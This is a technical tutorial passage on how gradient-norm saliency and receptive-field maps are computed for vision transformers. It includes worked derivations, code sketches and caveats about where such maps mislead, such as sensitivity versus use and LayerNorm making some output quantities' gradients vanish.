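# Gradient-norm saliency and receptive-field maps for vision transformers: how they are computed and where they mislead

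## What a gradient map of a vision transformer measures

A gradient map of a vision transformer is laid over an input image and colours each patch by how fast some output of the network changes as that patch changes. A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches, represents each patch by a vector, and mixes these vectors over a stack of layers. After a few layers, any one vector may contain information from every part of the image. To find out which parts it depends on, researchers differentiate it with respect to the input and colour the patches by the size of the derivatives. The map takes little computation and looks easy to read, but how far that reading can be trusted depends on how the network is built and on what a derivative measures.

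### From an image to 196 tokens

The design comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020). A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches 16 pixels on a side, gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each containing 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The network flattens each patch into a row of numbers and multiplies it by a learned matrix to produce a vector of fixed length. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the paper's three models, that vector also happens to have 768 entries. The vector is called the patch's *image token*, and it keeps this name from layer to layer while its contents change.

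The network adds one more vector, the *CLS token* (for "class"), which belongs to no patch and starts from the same learned values for every image. By the last layer it contains information from the image tokens, and the classifier computes its prediction from it. The image-text model SigLIP instead uses an extra attention layer to pool the final image tokens into one vector, as *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) describes.

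At the start, the network also adds a learned vector, called a position embedding, to each of the 197 tokens. The rest of the architecture treats the tokens as an unordered set (Turner, 2023, *An Introduction to Transformers*), so without position embeddings, shuffling the image patches would produce the same tokens in shuffled order.

The tokens then pass through a series of blocks (12 in ViT-Base), each with two sublayers. The attention sublayer computes, for each token, a weighted average over all tokens, including itself. To set the weights, the network computes a "query" vector for the receiving token and a "key" vector for every token, takes their dot products, and divides by the square root of the vectors' dimension. A softmax then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. ViT-Base does this in 12 parallel heads, each with its own learned projections, and combines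 the results. The other sublayer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small two-layer network that processes each token separately, so information moves between patches only through attention.

Two further parts matter a good deal for gradients. A *residual connection* adds a sublayer's input, unchanged, to its output, so that the sublayer only contributes a correction. *LayerNorm* takes a single token, subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain and bias to each entry. In a *pre-norm block*, LayerNorm acts on the input of each sublayer and leaves the residual path alone. With $z_{\ell-1}$ for the tokens that enter block $\ell$, Dosovitskiy and colleagues write:

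$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

MSA is the multi-head attention sublayer. After 12 blocks, each image token is its initial value plus 24 corrections, two per block.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) observe in *ViT-5* that this core design has hardly changed since 2020 and that recent vision-language models such as SigLIP-2 and Qwen3-VL use essentially the same one. Their update keeps the sequence of attention and MLP but replaces LayerNorm with RMSNorm, which rescales a token without centring it. It also adds a position encoding that acts inside attention and four "register" tokens that, like CLS, do not represent a patch.

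### Gradient, Jacobian and back-propagation

A derivative is the rate at which a function's value changes as its input changes. A function of several inputs has one partial derivative for each, and the *gradient* is the list of them. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, work through this example:

$$y = \ln x_1 + x_1 x_2 - \sin x_2$$

At $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 5$, $y$ is about 11.652. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $1/x_1 + x_2 = 5.5$, and with respect to $x_2$ it is $x_1 - \cos x_2 \approx 1.716$. So if $x_1$ rises by 0.01, $y$ rises by about 0.055, while the same step in $x_2$ adds about 0.017. The Euclidean length of the gradient, $\sqrt{5.5^2 + 1.716^2} \approx 5.76$, is the slope of $y$ in its steepest direction.

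These rates hold for small steps. If $x_2$ rises by a whole unit, the gradient predicts an increase of 1.72, but the true increase is 1.32.

Suppose the function returned a second number as well, say $x_1 x_2$. There would then be four derivatives, and the table that holds them, with one row per output and one column per input, is the *Jacobian*:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 5.5 & 1.716 \\ 5 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

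In a transformer, this table is too large to inspect. The *output token* is the token, CLS or image, whose dependence on the input one wants to map. In ViT-Base it has 768 entries, and the 196 image tokens together have 150,528, so the Jacobian between them holds about 116 million numbers. Practitioners therefore differentiate a single number, the *output quantity*, which may be the length of the output token, the score of a class or the training loss.

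Reducing the output to one number also makes the calculation fast, because back-propagation then needs only one backward pass. Back-propagation first evaluates the function and stores every intermediate result. It then works backwards from the output, applying the chain rule at each operation and adding up the contributions wherever a variable affects the output by more than one route. In the example, $x_2$ affects the output through the product, which contributes 2, and through the sine, which contributes −0.284, for a total of 1.716. An image patch affects a transformer's output by a vast number of routes through heads, MLPs and residual connections, and the backward pass adds up their signed contributions.

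One backward pass gives the derivative of the output quantity with respect to every input. Estimating these derivatives by nudging each of the 150,528 inputs and rerunning the network would take 150,528 extra runs. Baydin and colleagues report that the gradient typically takes two to three times as much computation as evaluating the function, and always less than six times as much; the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a factor of four to five. Neither factor grows with the number of inputs. The backward pass does need extra memory, because the intermediate results must be stored until it has used them. Each pass also covers only one output number, so a full Jacobian for an output token of 768 entries would need 768 backward passes.

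Training uses the backward pass to compute derivatives with respect to the network's weights. For a gradient map, the weights stay fixed, and the map uses the derivatives with respect to the image, or to the image tokens at some layer, which the backward pass computes along the way.

### Saliency maps

Turning such a gradient into a picture is an older idea than the vision transformer. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to a convolutional network, the kind of architecture in which each unit computes its value from a small window of the layer below. They began with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so that the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates its score for class $c$:

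$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

One backward pass yields $w$, the gradient of the class score with respect to the input image. "Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" takes the largest absolute value of $w$ among the three colour channels at each pixel to make a *saliency map*. The paper interprets the map as showing which pixels would need to change least to affect the score most, and expects those pixels to lie on the object. As a check, it converts the maps into bounding boxes for the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. The error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on object locations. That is respectable for a network trained only on class labels. It is evidence that large gradients tend to fall on the object, but only indirect evidence about what the network relied on to name it.

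For a vision transformer, tokens are a more convenient unit than pixels. The *gradient norm* of an image token is the Euclidean length of the gradient of the output quantity with respect to that token. A map consists of 196 gradient norms, one per patch. When the output quantity is the length of an output token, the map is a *receptive-field map*.

### Theoretical and effective receptive fields

A unit's receptive field, in the usual sense, is the region of the input that can affect it. In a convolutional network, the architecture determines this region. After ten layers of 3 × 3 convolutions with no downsampling, each unit has a receptive field of 21 × 21 pixels.

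Pixels inside the square differ greatly in their influence on the unit. Along a single row, 8,953 routes lead from the central pixel up through the ten layers to the unit, but only one leads from the pixel at the edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that, with equal weights and no nonlinearity, the gradient's profile approaches a bell curve. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{n(k^2-1)/12}$ pixels for $n$ layers of width $k$, or 2.6 pixels here. They call the full square the *theoretical* receptive field and the part of it with non-negligible influence the *effective receptive field* (ERF). The width of the theoretical field grows in proportion to $n$, while that of the effective field grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. The proof covers simplified networks, but their experiments with random weights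 and nonlinear units also gave shapes close to the bell curve.

Papers define "effective receptive field" differently. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses it for the area that can influence a neuron, which Luo and colleagues call the theoretical receptive field.

The theoretical receptive field of a vision transformer is the whole image after a single attention layer, because softmax weights are never exactly zero and every token therefore depends to some degree on every patch. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) contrasts this with a single 3 × 3 convolution, which cannot detect any pattern larger than its own window. The exceptions are models that restrict attention to windows. *A Distributed Framework for Privacy-Enhanced Vision Transformers on the Edge* (2025) describes one with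 32 attention layers in four groups, each with seven window layers followed by a global one. Before the eighth layer, which is the first global one, a token in that model can draw only on its own window.

In a vision transformer with global attention, the theoretical receptive field is the whole image from the first block on, whatever the network has learned, so how far a token's dependence actually extends has to be measured. Dosovitskiy and colleagues averaged the distance over which attention heads gather information and found that in the lowest layers some heads spread their weight over most of the image while others concentrated it on nearby patches. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) averaged gradients over 32 images and found that effective receptive fields were local in the lower layers and became much more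 global about midway through the network. Tokens also depended strongly on their own patches. Raghu and colleagues attribute this to the residual connections, and in support they show that the central peak is far weaker when the gradient is taken of the attention sublayer's output before the residual addition. *VisionHOPE* (2026) averaged gradient maps over 50,000 images and found that those of DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, were concentrated around the centre at the second block.

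In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026), the gradient-based receptive fields of trained models grew from layer to layer, while the maps of untrained models looked much the same at every layer. The growth must therefore come from the learned weights.

### Sensitivity and use

Every gradient map measures *sensitivity*, meaning how much an output changes when the input changes very slightly. Most people who consult one want to know which patches the network relies on. This is *use*, meaning how much the output would change if one removed or replaced the information in a token.

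A gradient map of a vision transformer measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each part of the image, which can differ from how much the output depends on that part being there. In bread dough, for example, three extra grams of salt change the taste noticeably, while three extra grams of flour do not. A gradient map of the recipe would correctly show the salt as bright and the flour as almost dark, even though a baker can make a dull loaf without salt and no loaf at all without flour.

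Researchers often move from sensitivity to use without comment. Luo and colleagues define the partial derivative as the effect of a small change and conclude in the same sentence that it is "a natural measure of the importance" of a pixel. Conversely, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of an image to find which ones mattered for the classification. They called this a sensitivity analysis, though in the terms used here it tests use.

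Testing which connections a model uses can reveal what inspecting its architecture would not. The attention layers in Stable Diffusion, an image generator, can in principle connect any two positions. *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025) found that replacing all of these layers with attention over a 13 × 13 neighbourhood left image quality intact, so the model did not need the long-range connections to maintain quality.

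Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that a plausible heatmap does not establish what a model relies on, and that one has to change the image and record how the model's response changes. They are promoting their own masking method, but their point doesn't depend on it, because a gradient describes the network's behaviour only very close to one input. Gradient maps are attractive because they need only one backward pass, whereas covering each of the 196 patches in turn takes 196 runs of the network. Covering patches one at a time can also miss patches that matter only in combination, and it requires choosing a replacement for each patch, since even a grey square is an input that the network may respond to.

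## Computing the map from the norm of an output token

Computing a receptive-field map takes a forward pass, a backward pass and a few lines of code. In *Learning 1D Causal Visual Representation with De-focus Attention Networks*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compute the map for one block of the network at a time. It shows how strongly the block's output CLS token depends on each input image token.

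### The procedure

For ViT-Base and a 224-pixel image, the steps are:

1. Fix the weights, switch off anything random that the network uses only in training, and run the image through the network as far as the chosen block.
2. Keep the tokens that enter the block. The image tokens among them are $x_1, \dots, x_{196}$.
3. Run the block, pick out the output token $y$ (here CLS) and compute its length $s = \|y\|$.
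4. Back-propagate from $s$ to the stored tokens. This gives each image token a gradient of 768 numbers.
5. Take the Euclidean length $r_i$ of each image token's gradient.
6. Divide the 196 lengths by the largest of them.
7. Arrange the results in a 14 by 14 grid and lay it over the image.

In code that resembles PyTorch:

```
x = tokens_entering(block, image)      # 197 x 768, CLS in row 0
x = x.detach().requires_grad_()        # start recording here
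y = block(x)[0]                        # CLS token leaving the block
s = y.norm()
g = grad(s, x)                         # 197 x 768
r = g[1:].norm(dim=1)                  # one length per image token
heatmap = (r / r.max()).reshape(14, 14)
```

The call to `detach` cuts off the record of earlier computations, so the backward pass runs through only one block. Step 5 is also common practice for language models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the norm of a token's gradient as the usual way to get one score per token. Dividing by the maximum is one of several possible scalings.

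The indexing depends on how the network orders its tokens. A standard vision transformer puts CLS first, but Tao and colleagues put it last in their own networks, where a token can draw only on the tokens before it. Any register tokens must be removed along with CLS. The reshape also assumes that the patches run row by row. For object detection, Tao and colleagues cut a large image into 224-pixel sections and feed them in one after another, so a plain reshape would put many patches in the wrong place.

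Some networks have no CLS token. In *Vision-TTT*, Kong, Xiao and colleagues (2026) classify an image by averaging the final image tokens. To compare the effective receptive fields of several networks, they instead map how the output at the central position depends on the input.

The procedure does not need access to the attention weights, which helps because fast implementations do not keep them. *FlashAttention* (2022) presents an attention routine that processes the tokens in chunks, never stores the full table of weights, and recomputes the pieces it needs during the backward pass. Its gradients match those of standard attention up to rounding.

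### What the formula measures

Let $J_i$ be the Jacobian of $y$ with respect to $x_i$, a table of 768 by 768 derivatives. The derivative of $\|y\|$ with respect to $y$ is $y/\|y\|$, the vector of length one that points the same way as $y$. The chain rule combines the two:

$$r_i = \left\| J_i^\top \frac{y}{\|y\|} \right\|$$

Back-propagation computes this product without writing out $J_i$. Before the division by the maximum, $r_i = 0.5$ means that moving $x_i$ by 0.01 in the most effective direction makes $y$ longer by about 0.005.

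The formula counts only changes that make $y$ longer or shorter. Suppose $y = (3, 4)$, with length 5, and $y$ moves by $(4, -3)$ per unit increase in some input. Raising the input by 0.1 takes $y$ to $(3.4, 3.7)$. This turns the vector by almost 6 degrees but only increases its length to 5.025, and the gradient of the length at the starting point is exactly zero. A patch that only turns the output token is therefore black on the map, even if it turns the token a lot.

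An older method counts changes in the output token's direction as much as changes in its length, but it needs one backward pass for each entry of the token. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, take the norm of the whole Jacobian between an input word and a token deeper in BERT, a language model. They divide each norm by the sum over all input tokens to get that word's share. The median share of a token's own input word is 30.6% after BERT's first layer and 10.7% after the last.

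Since $y/\|y\|$ has length one, $r_i$ is at most the norm of $J_i$. So before any rescaling, the one-pass map can understate how much the output token depends on a patch but cannot overstate it. Maps computed from other output quantities, such as a class score, measure change in other directions.

### Three maps from one paper

Tao and colleagues wanted a vision model that processes images the way language models process text, with each token drawing only on earlier ones. Such *causal* models tend to do slightly worse than ordinary ones. In their comparison, DeiT-Base, a standard vision transformer, correctly classifies 81.8% of ImageNet's validation images, and 80.1% when its attention is causal. They used three kinds of map to look for the cause of this gap and to illustrate their remedies.

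| Name in the paper | Output quantity | What the map shows |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive field | Length of the CLS token leaving a block | Gradient norm of each image token entering that block |
| Approximated attention map | Length of each image token leaving a block | A square table of gradient norms, with a row for each output token, a column for each input token, and the diagonal set to 0 |
| Gradient map | Training loss | Gradient norm of each image token entering the chosen block |

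They set the diagonal of the attention map to zero because the residual connection copies each token into its own output, which would add a bright line unrelated to attention. Using gradients also lets them plot the same kind of map for Mamba, which carries a running summary along the sequence and has no softmax attention weights to display.

The training loss is computed at the end of the network, so the paper's "gradient map" covers everything from the chosen block onwards, while the receptive field and the attention map each cover a single block. *Loss-gradient map* is a clearer name for it. Names in this field are unreliable. For example, the "gradient magnitude map" of Kong and colleagues uses the gradient of a different loss, taken with respect to a set of weights rather than the tokens. Their network reduces that loss while it processes an image.

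In the causal models, the attention maps and loss-gradient maps are bright at a few tokens and dark elsewhere, especially in the deeper layers. Tao and colleagues call this "over-focus". They infer that it keeps a model from extracting varied features and leaves most tokens with little useful gradient during training. They show these maps at four depths: layers 3, 6, 9 and 11 of the 12-layer transformers, and the corresponding layers of a 24-layer Mamba.

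One of their remedies is *drop path*, which randomly switches off a block's contribution during training, so that tokens pass through on the residual connection alone. They reason that information from a distant token can reach the prediction either in short hops over many layers or in one jump within a layer. If blocks often drop out, the short hops become unreliable, and training should favour the long jump. They therefore raise the drop rate steadily from 0.1 to 0.7 during training. As evidence, they show that receptive-field maps at layer 22 of 24 cover more of the image with this schedule than without it. They conclude that without heavy drop path, the network tends to use fewer tokens per layer and rely on depth.

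The maps show only that, for these images, the length of the CLS token leaving layer 22 was sensitive to more of the tokens entering that layer in one trained model than in the other. Tao and colleagues chose the images at random, which guards against hand-picking, but a few random images give a poor estimate of an average. *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields* (2023) warns that a gradient map from one image depends strongly on that image rather than on the properties of the transformer. The maps also can't show whether the other model relied on depth, because that depends on the layers below, which they leave out. Testing this would take maps of all 24 layers, averaged over many images, and preferably several training runs of each model.

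The case for drop path as a training technique rests on a separate experiment. Tao and colleagues trained their Mamba-based network with different drop rates and measured its accuracy on ImageNet:

| Drop path rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79.6% |
| 0.4 | 81.6% |
| 0.7 | 80.9% |
| Rising from 0.1 to 0.7 | 82.0% |

They report no spread over repeated runs, so the 0.4-point difference between the schedule and a constant rate of 0.4 could be noise. The 2.4-point difference between the schedule and a rate of 0.1 is harder to attribute to chance. The experiment shows that the schedule helps this network, which is not a vision transformer, but it does not show that a wider receptive field is the reason. Drop path also makes it harder for a network to memorise its training images, which alone could raise accuracy.

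They also test another remedy, which adds an *auxiliary loss* computed from the average of all the final image tokens to the training loss. The loss-gradient map at layer 22 then becomes denser, but some of that change follows from how the map is defined. The map differentiates the training loss, which now depends directly on every final image token, so each token would receive some extra gradient even if the network's attention had not changed. A fairer comparison would differentiate the same quantity in both models, such as the part of the loss that comes from CLS. Accuracy did rise with the auxiliary loss, from 81.6% to 82.0%.

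### The gradient through one attention head

The name "approximated attention map" implies that gradient norms approximate attention weights. For a single attention head, we can work out exactly how closely they do.

The output token has query $q$, and each token $x_j$ has key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and value $v_j = W_V x_j$, where $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices. The attention weights $a_j$ are the softmax of the scores $q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a key, and the head's output is $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$. To keep the algebra short, we leave out LayerNorm, the residual connection and everything after the head, so $y = o$ and the output's direction is $u = o/\|o\|$.

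If an image token $x_i$ is not the output token, changing it leaves $q$ fixed and can affect $o$ through two paths.

The *value path* is the direct one. A change in $v_i$ changes $o$ by $a_i$ times as much, so the gradient along this path is $a_i W_V^\top u$.

The *key path* runs through the attention weights. If the score of token $i$ rises by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its own weight rises by $a_i(1-a_i)\varepsilon$, and every other weight $a_j$ falls by $a_i a_j \varepsilon$, because the weights must add up to one. Together, these changes move $o$ by $\varepsilon\, a_i (v_i - o)$ and change its length by $\varepsilon\, a_i\, u \cdot (v_i - o)$. The gradient of the score with respect to $x_i$ is $W_K^\top q/\sqrt{d}$.

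The sum of the two paths is the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial \|o\|}{\partial x_i} = a_i\left[\, W_V^\top u + \big(u \cdot (v_i - o)\big)\,\frac{W_K^\top q}{\sqrt{d}} \,\right]$$

*FlashAttention* derives the same two terms step by step for use in training. *TurboPairFormer* (2026), which speeds up the training of a protein-folding model, gives them with the factor $1/\sqrt{d}$. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) gives the full Jacobian, which has one more term for the output token itself, because changing that token changes $q$ and therefore all the scores.

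For each token, the value path contributes the same vector, $W_V^\top u$, scaled by that token's attention weight. If this were the only path, the gradient norms of one head would be exactly proportional to its attention weights. For tokens other than the output token, any deviation from this proportionality therefore comes from the key path.

The sign of the key path depends on whether $v_i$ extends further than $o$ in the direction $u$. More attention to token $i$ lengthens the output if it does and shortens it if $v_i$ falls short. The two paths can then reinforce or partly cancel each other, depending on how $W_V^\top u$ and $W_K^\top q$ line up. The key-path terms sum to zero over all the tokens in the average, because weighted deviations from a weighted mean always do.

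How much the key path matters in a trained network has to be measured. In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) compared attention weights with gradient-based shares for every head of BERT on 1,800 text examples of at most 64 tokens. They used the norm of the whole Jacobian, as Brunner and colleagues had done. The mean correlation was above 0.85 for 90% of the heads and above 0.7 for all but two. This suggests that gradients within a single head mostly follow attention, at least in BERT and on short texts.

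Pascual and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the gradient being only a first-order approximation. Another possible explanation, based on the formula, is that the exact derivative includes the key path, so the two quantities would differ even for infinitely small changes. When they traced the head outputs back to the original input words instead of the tokens entering the head, the gradient and attention patterns diverged because earlier layers had already mixed the words.

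A real block has several heads, an output projection and an MLP. The backward pass adds their contributions as vectors before the norm is computed, so contributions from different heads can also cancel.

### An example with three tokens

Small numbers make the two paths visible. Let each token be a single number, and let the query, key and value maps all multiply by 1. The output token has the value 1, so its query is 1, and for simplicity it takes no part in the average. It attends to three image tokens: A = ln 5 ≈ 1.609, B = ln 3 ≈ 1.099 and C = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The softmax undoes the logarithms, and the attention weights come out as 5/10, 3/10 and 2/10. The head's output is

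$$o = 0.5 \times 1.609 + 0.3 \times 1.099 + 0.2 \times 0.693 \approx 1.273$$

With $u = 1$ and $d = 1$, the gradient formula reduces to $a_i\,[1 + (v_i - o)]$. The last column of the table gives the change in the output after removing a token and rescaling the other two weights to sum to one.

| Token | Attention | Value path | Key path | Gradient | Divided by maximum | Change on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
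| A | 0.5 | 0.500 | +0.168 | 0.668 | 1 | −0.337 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.300 | −0.052 | 0.248 | 0.37 | +0.075 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.200 | −0.116 | 0.084 | 0.13 | +0.145 |

For token C, the paths have opposite effects. Raising C by 0.01 adds 0.002 to the output, because C contributes a fifth of the average. But a higher C also receives more attention, and since its value is below the average, this lowers the output by about 0.0012, leaving a net rise of only 0.0008. Token A's value is above the average, so the key path adds to the effect. The gradients are therefore more uneven than the attention weights, which would be 1, 0.6 and 0.4 after division by the maximum.

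B is almost three times as bright as C on the gradient map, yet removing C changes the output almost twice as much as removing B. Removing a token shifts the output by $a_i(o - v_i)/(1 - a_i)$, which depends on how far the token's value $v_i$ is from the average $o$. B's value is close to the average, so removing it changes little, whereas C's value is farther away and lowers the output. In this example, a token exactly one unit below the average would have a gradient of zero because its two paths would cancel, but removing it would still change the output. The attention weights also rank B above C, so plotting attention instead would not have helped.

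The ranking also depends on what replaces the token. A token that is set to zero rather than removed still receives some attention, which lowers the average. The output then falls by 0.493 for A, 0.094 for B and 0.013 for C, the same order as the gradients gave.

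## Choosing the output quantity to differentiate

The output quantity determines which changes in the output token appear in a gradient map. Changing it takes one line of code, and some choices produce a reasonable-looking map that contains no information.

Let $s$ be any number computed from the output token $y$, and let $v$ be the gradient of $s$ with respect to $y$. By the chain rule, the gradient of $s$ with respect to image token $x_i$ is $J_i^\top v$, where $J_i$ is the Jacobian of $y$ with respect to $x_i$. This Jacobian does not depend on $s$, so choosing an output quantity amounts to choosing $v$, a direction in the token's 768-dimensional space. A patch is bright when small changes to it can move $y$ a long way in that direction. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) build a family of maps for language models on this idea in *Jacobian Scopes*. They prove that if $v$ has length one,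 a small change of size $\varepsilon$ in an input token moves the output along $v$ by at most $\varepsilon$ times the gradient norm. Each map takes one backward pass from $v \cdot y$, with $v$ held constant.

### The direction behind each quantity

The norm gives $v = y/\|y\|$, and the squared norm gives $v = 2y$, which is the same vector scaled by $2\|y\|$. All patches share this factor, so the two maps are identical once each is divided by its maximum. The choice matters only when unscaled maps are averaged over several images, because the squared norm gives more weight to images whose output tokens have large norms.

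The *channel mean* is the average of the token's 768 entries, or channels, so every entry of $v$ is 1/768. This direction is the same for every image, which makes maps easier to compare, but it has no particular meaning in the network. A patch that raises half the channels and lowers the other half by the same amount leaves the mean unchanged.

*VisionHOPE* sums the positive activations of the four central features instead. The direction $v$ then has a 1 for every positive channel and a 0 for every negative one, so the channels included in the sum vary from image to image. Blocks in ResNet-50, a convolutional network in the same comparison, end by setting negative values to zero, so the sum covers every channel, whereas in a vision transformer it leaves out the negative ones.

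For a class score, $v$ is the row $w_c$ of the classifier's weight matrix, provided that $y$ is the vector the classifier receives. This is the natural choice for a question about one class, but softmax probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so part of $w_c$ is arbitrary. Adding the same vector to every row would change all the class-score maps without changing any prediction, and if that shared part is large, the maps for different classes look alike. The shared part cancels in the difference between two scores. With $v = w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}}$, the map shows which patches shift the balance between cat and dog. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) use such differences in language models, for example the score of "she" minus the score of "he".

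The training loss also compares classes. If the network gives class $k$ the probability $p_k$ and the true class is $c$, the usual cross-entropy loss has

$$v = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_c = -(1-p_c)\,(w_c - \bar w),$$

where $\bar w$ is the average of the other classes' rows, weighted by their probabilities. A loss-gradient map is therefore a map of the true class against its rivals, multiplied by $1 - p_c$. When $p_c$ rises from 0.5 to 0.99, that factor shrinks fiftyfold. Division by the maximum hides the shrinkage on a single image, but in an unscaled average over many images, the ones the network gets wrong dominate.

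Someone who wants to capture every change in the prediction might differentiate the distance between the original prediction and the disturbed one. This fails. As Liu and colleagues point out, the distance is zero at the undisturbed input, which is its minimum, so its gradient is zero for every token. The cosine between the original output token and the disturbed one fails in the same way, because it starts at its maximum. Liu and colleagues instead look for the direction in which a small move of $y$ changes the predicted probabilities most. This is the leading eigenvector of

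$$F = W^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)W,$$

where $W$ is the matrix of classifier rows and $p$ the vector of probabilities. They call the resulting map "Fisher Scope". It needs no extra passes through the network, since $F$ depends only on the last layer. In a test on one language model, using 256 eigenvectors instead of one improved the ranking of tokens only slightly and took 256 times as many backward passes.

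### Length, direction and the whole Jacobian

The earlier example with $y = (3, 4)$ showed that the norm registers only changes along the token's own direction. In ViT-Base, that is one direction out of 768. To see what the other 767 contribute, take a set of perpendicular unit vectors $e_1, \dots, e_{768}$ with $e_1 = y/\|y\|$. Then

$$\|J_i\|_F^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{768} \|J_i^\top e_k\|^2 = r_i^2 + t_i^2.$$

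The left side is the squared *Frobenius norm*, the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries. On the right, $r_i$ is the patch's value in the receptive-field map before scaling, and $t_i$ measures how strongly small changes to the patch affect the token's direction. If small changes to a patch moved $y$ equally in every direction, $r_i^2$ would be 1/768 of the total. The share in a trained network could be much larger or smaller, and the receptive-field map does not show it.

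The Frobenius norm counts every direction, but calculating it exactly takes 768 backward passes. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) describes an estimate that takes less computation. The paper uses the norm to train classifiers whose outputs change little when the input does, so the norm must be computed at every training step. The method draws a random unit vector $u$, back-propagates from $u \cdot y$ and squares the gradient norm. The average of this square over $n$ random vectors, multiplied by the number of outputs, estimates the squared Frobenius norm with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. On a small network for handwritten digits, one random vector per image gave almost the same training results as the exact calculation, with about 1.3 times the computation of ordinary training.

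But they trained on batches of 100 images, and much of the error cancelled within a batch, so a map of a single image needs more vectors. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) uses a variant that draws each entry of $u$ from a standard normal distribution, which removes the need to multiply by the number of outputs. With $n$ such vectors, the standard error of a patch's squared norm is at most $\sqrt{2/n}$ of its value. For 50 vectors this bound is 20%, or roughly 10% for the norm itself.

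A small change to the procedure gives a map of turning alone. Before each backward pass, one subtracts from $u$ its part along $y$:

```
yhat = (y / y.norm()).detach()
t2 = 0
for k in range(n):
    u = randn(768)
    u = u - (u @ yhat) * yhat       # no part along y remains
    g = grad(u @ y, x, retain_graph=True)
    t2 = t2 + g[1:].pow(2).sum(dim=1) / n
```

The call to `detach` is essential because without it, $u$ would stay perpendicular to $y$ as $y$ changes, so the product `u @ y` and its gradient would always be zero. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* applies the same idea to the input by leaving out changes along the input's own direction.

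When the output token is an image token, the Frobenius norm can make that token's own patch brighter than every other patch. Over a single block, the residual connection adds an identity matrix to the token's Jacobian with respect to its own input. The Frobenius norm of that matrix is $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$, whereas its contribution to the receptive-field map has length 1. The Frobenius norm also gives full weight to directions that have no effect on later layers.

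### Two quantities that LayerNorm holds constant

A vision transformer applies one more LayerNorm after its last block, and the output of that LayerNorm is an obvious place to compute the output quantity. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) gives a geometric description of LayerNorm without its learned gain and bias. Subtracting the mean projects a token onto the hyperplane perpendicular to the all-ones vector, and dividing by the standard deviation then scales it to length $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of channels.

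In ViT-Base, then, every token that leaves this LayerNorm has a length of 27.7 and a channel mean of 0, whatever the image shows, so the gradient of either quantity is zero. For example, LayerNorm turns the three-channel token $h = (1, 2, 6)$ into about $(-0.926, -0.463, 1.389)$. If the last channel rises to 7, the result is about $(-0.889, -0.508, 1.397)$. All three entries change, but their sum is still 0 and the length is still $\sqrt{3}$.

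Real implementations add a small constant $\epsilon$ under the square root to avoid division by zero. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) includes it in the formula, and the length is then slightly below $\sqrt{D}$:

$$\|\mathrm{LN}(h)\| = \sqrt{D}\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the channels in $h$. Differentiating this formula shows that a small change in the length of the centred token changes LayerNorm's output by only $\epsilon/(\sigma^2+\epsilon)$ times as much as an equally large change perpendicular to it. For $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $\sigma = 1$, this ratio is about one in a million. For $\sigma = 10$, it is about one in a hundred million, which is smaller than the relative rounding error of single-precision numbers, about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. The channel mean stays at exactly zero for any $\epsilon$, so its computed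 gradient is only rounding error.

Dividing by the maximum then turns this residue into a full-strength heatmap, because the largest value becomes 1 however small it was. The heatmap can resemble a genuine map for a random $v$, with bright and dark regions in plausible places. This is because much of the rounding error arises where the backward pass goes through the LayerNorm, leaving a tiny vector in an arbitrary direction that the backward pass then carries through the rest of the network. Printing the largest gradient norm before scaling exposes the problem, as does repeating the calculation in double precision. This account follows from the definition of LayerNorm by algebra and arithmetic, not from an experiment.

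RMSNorm also fixes the length at $\sqrt{D}$, but it leaves the channel mean free to vary, so only the norm fails there.

### What the learned gain restores

With a learned gain $\gamma_d$ and bias $\beta_d$ for each channel, and $z$ for the normalised token, the channel mean of the output is

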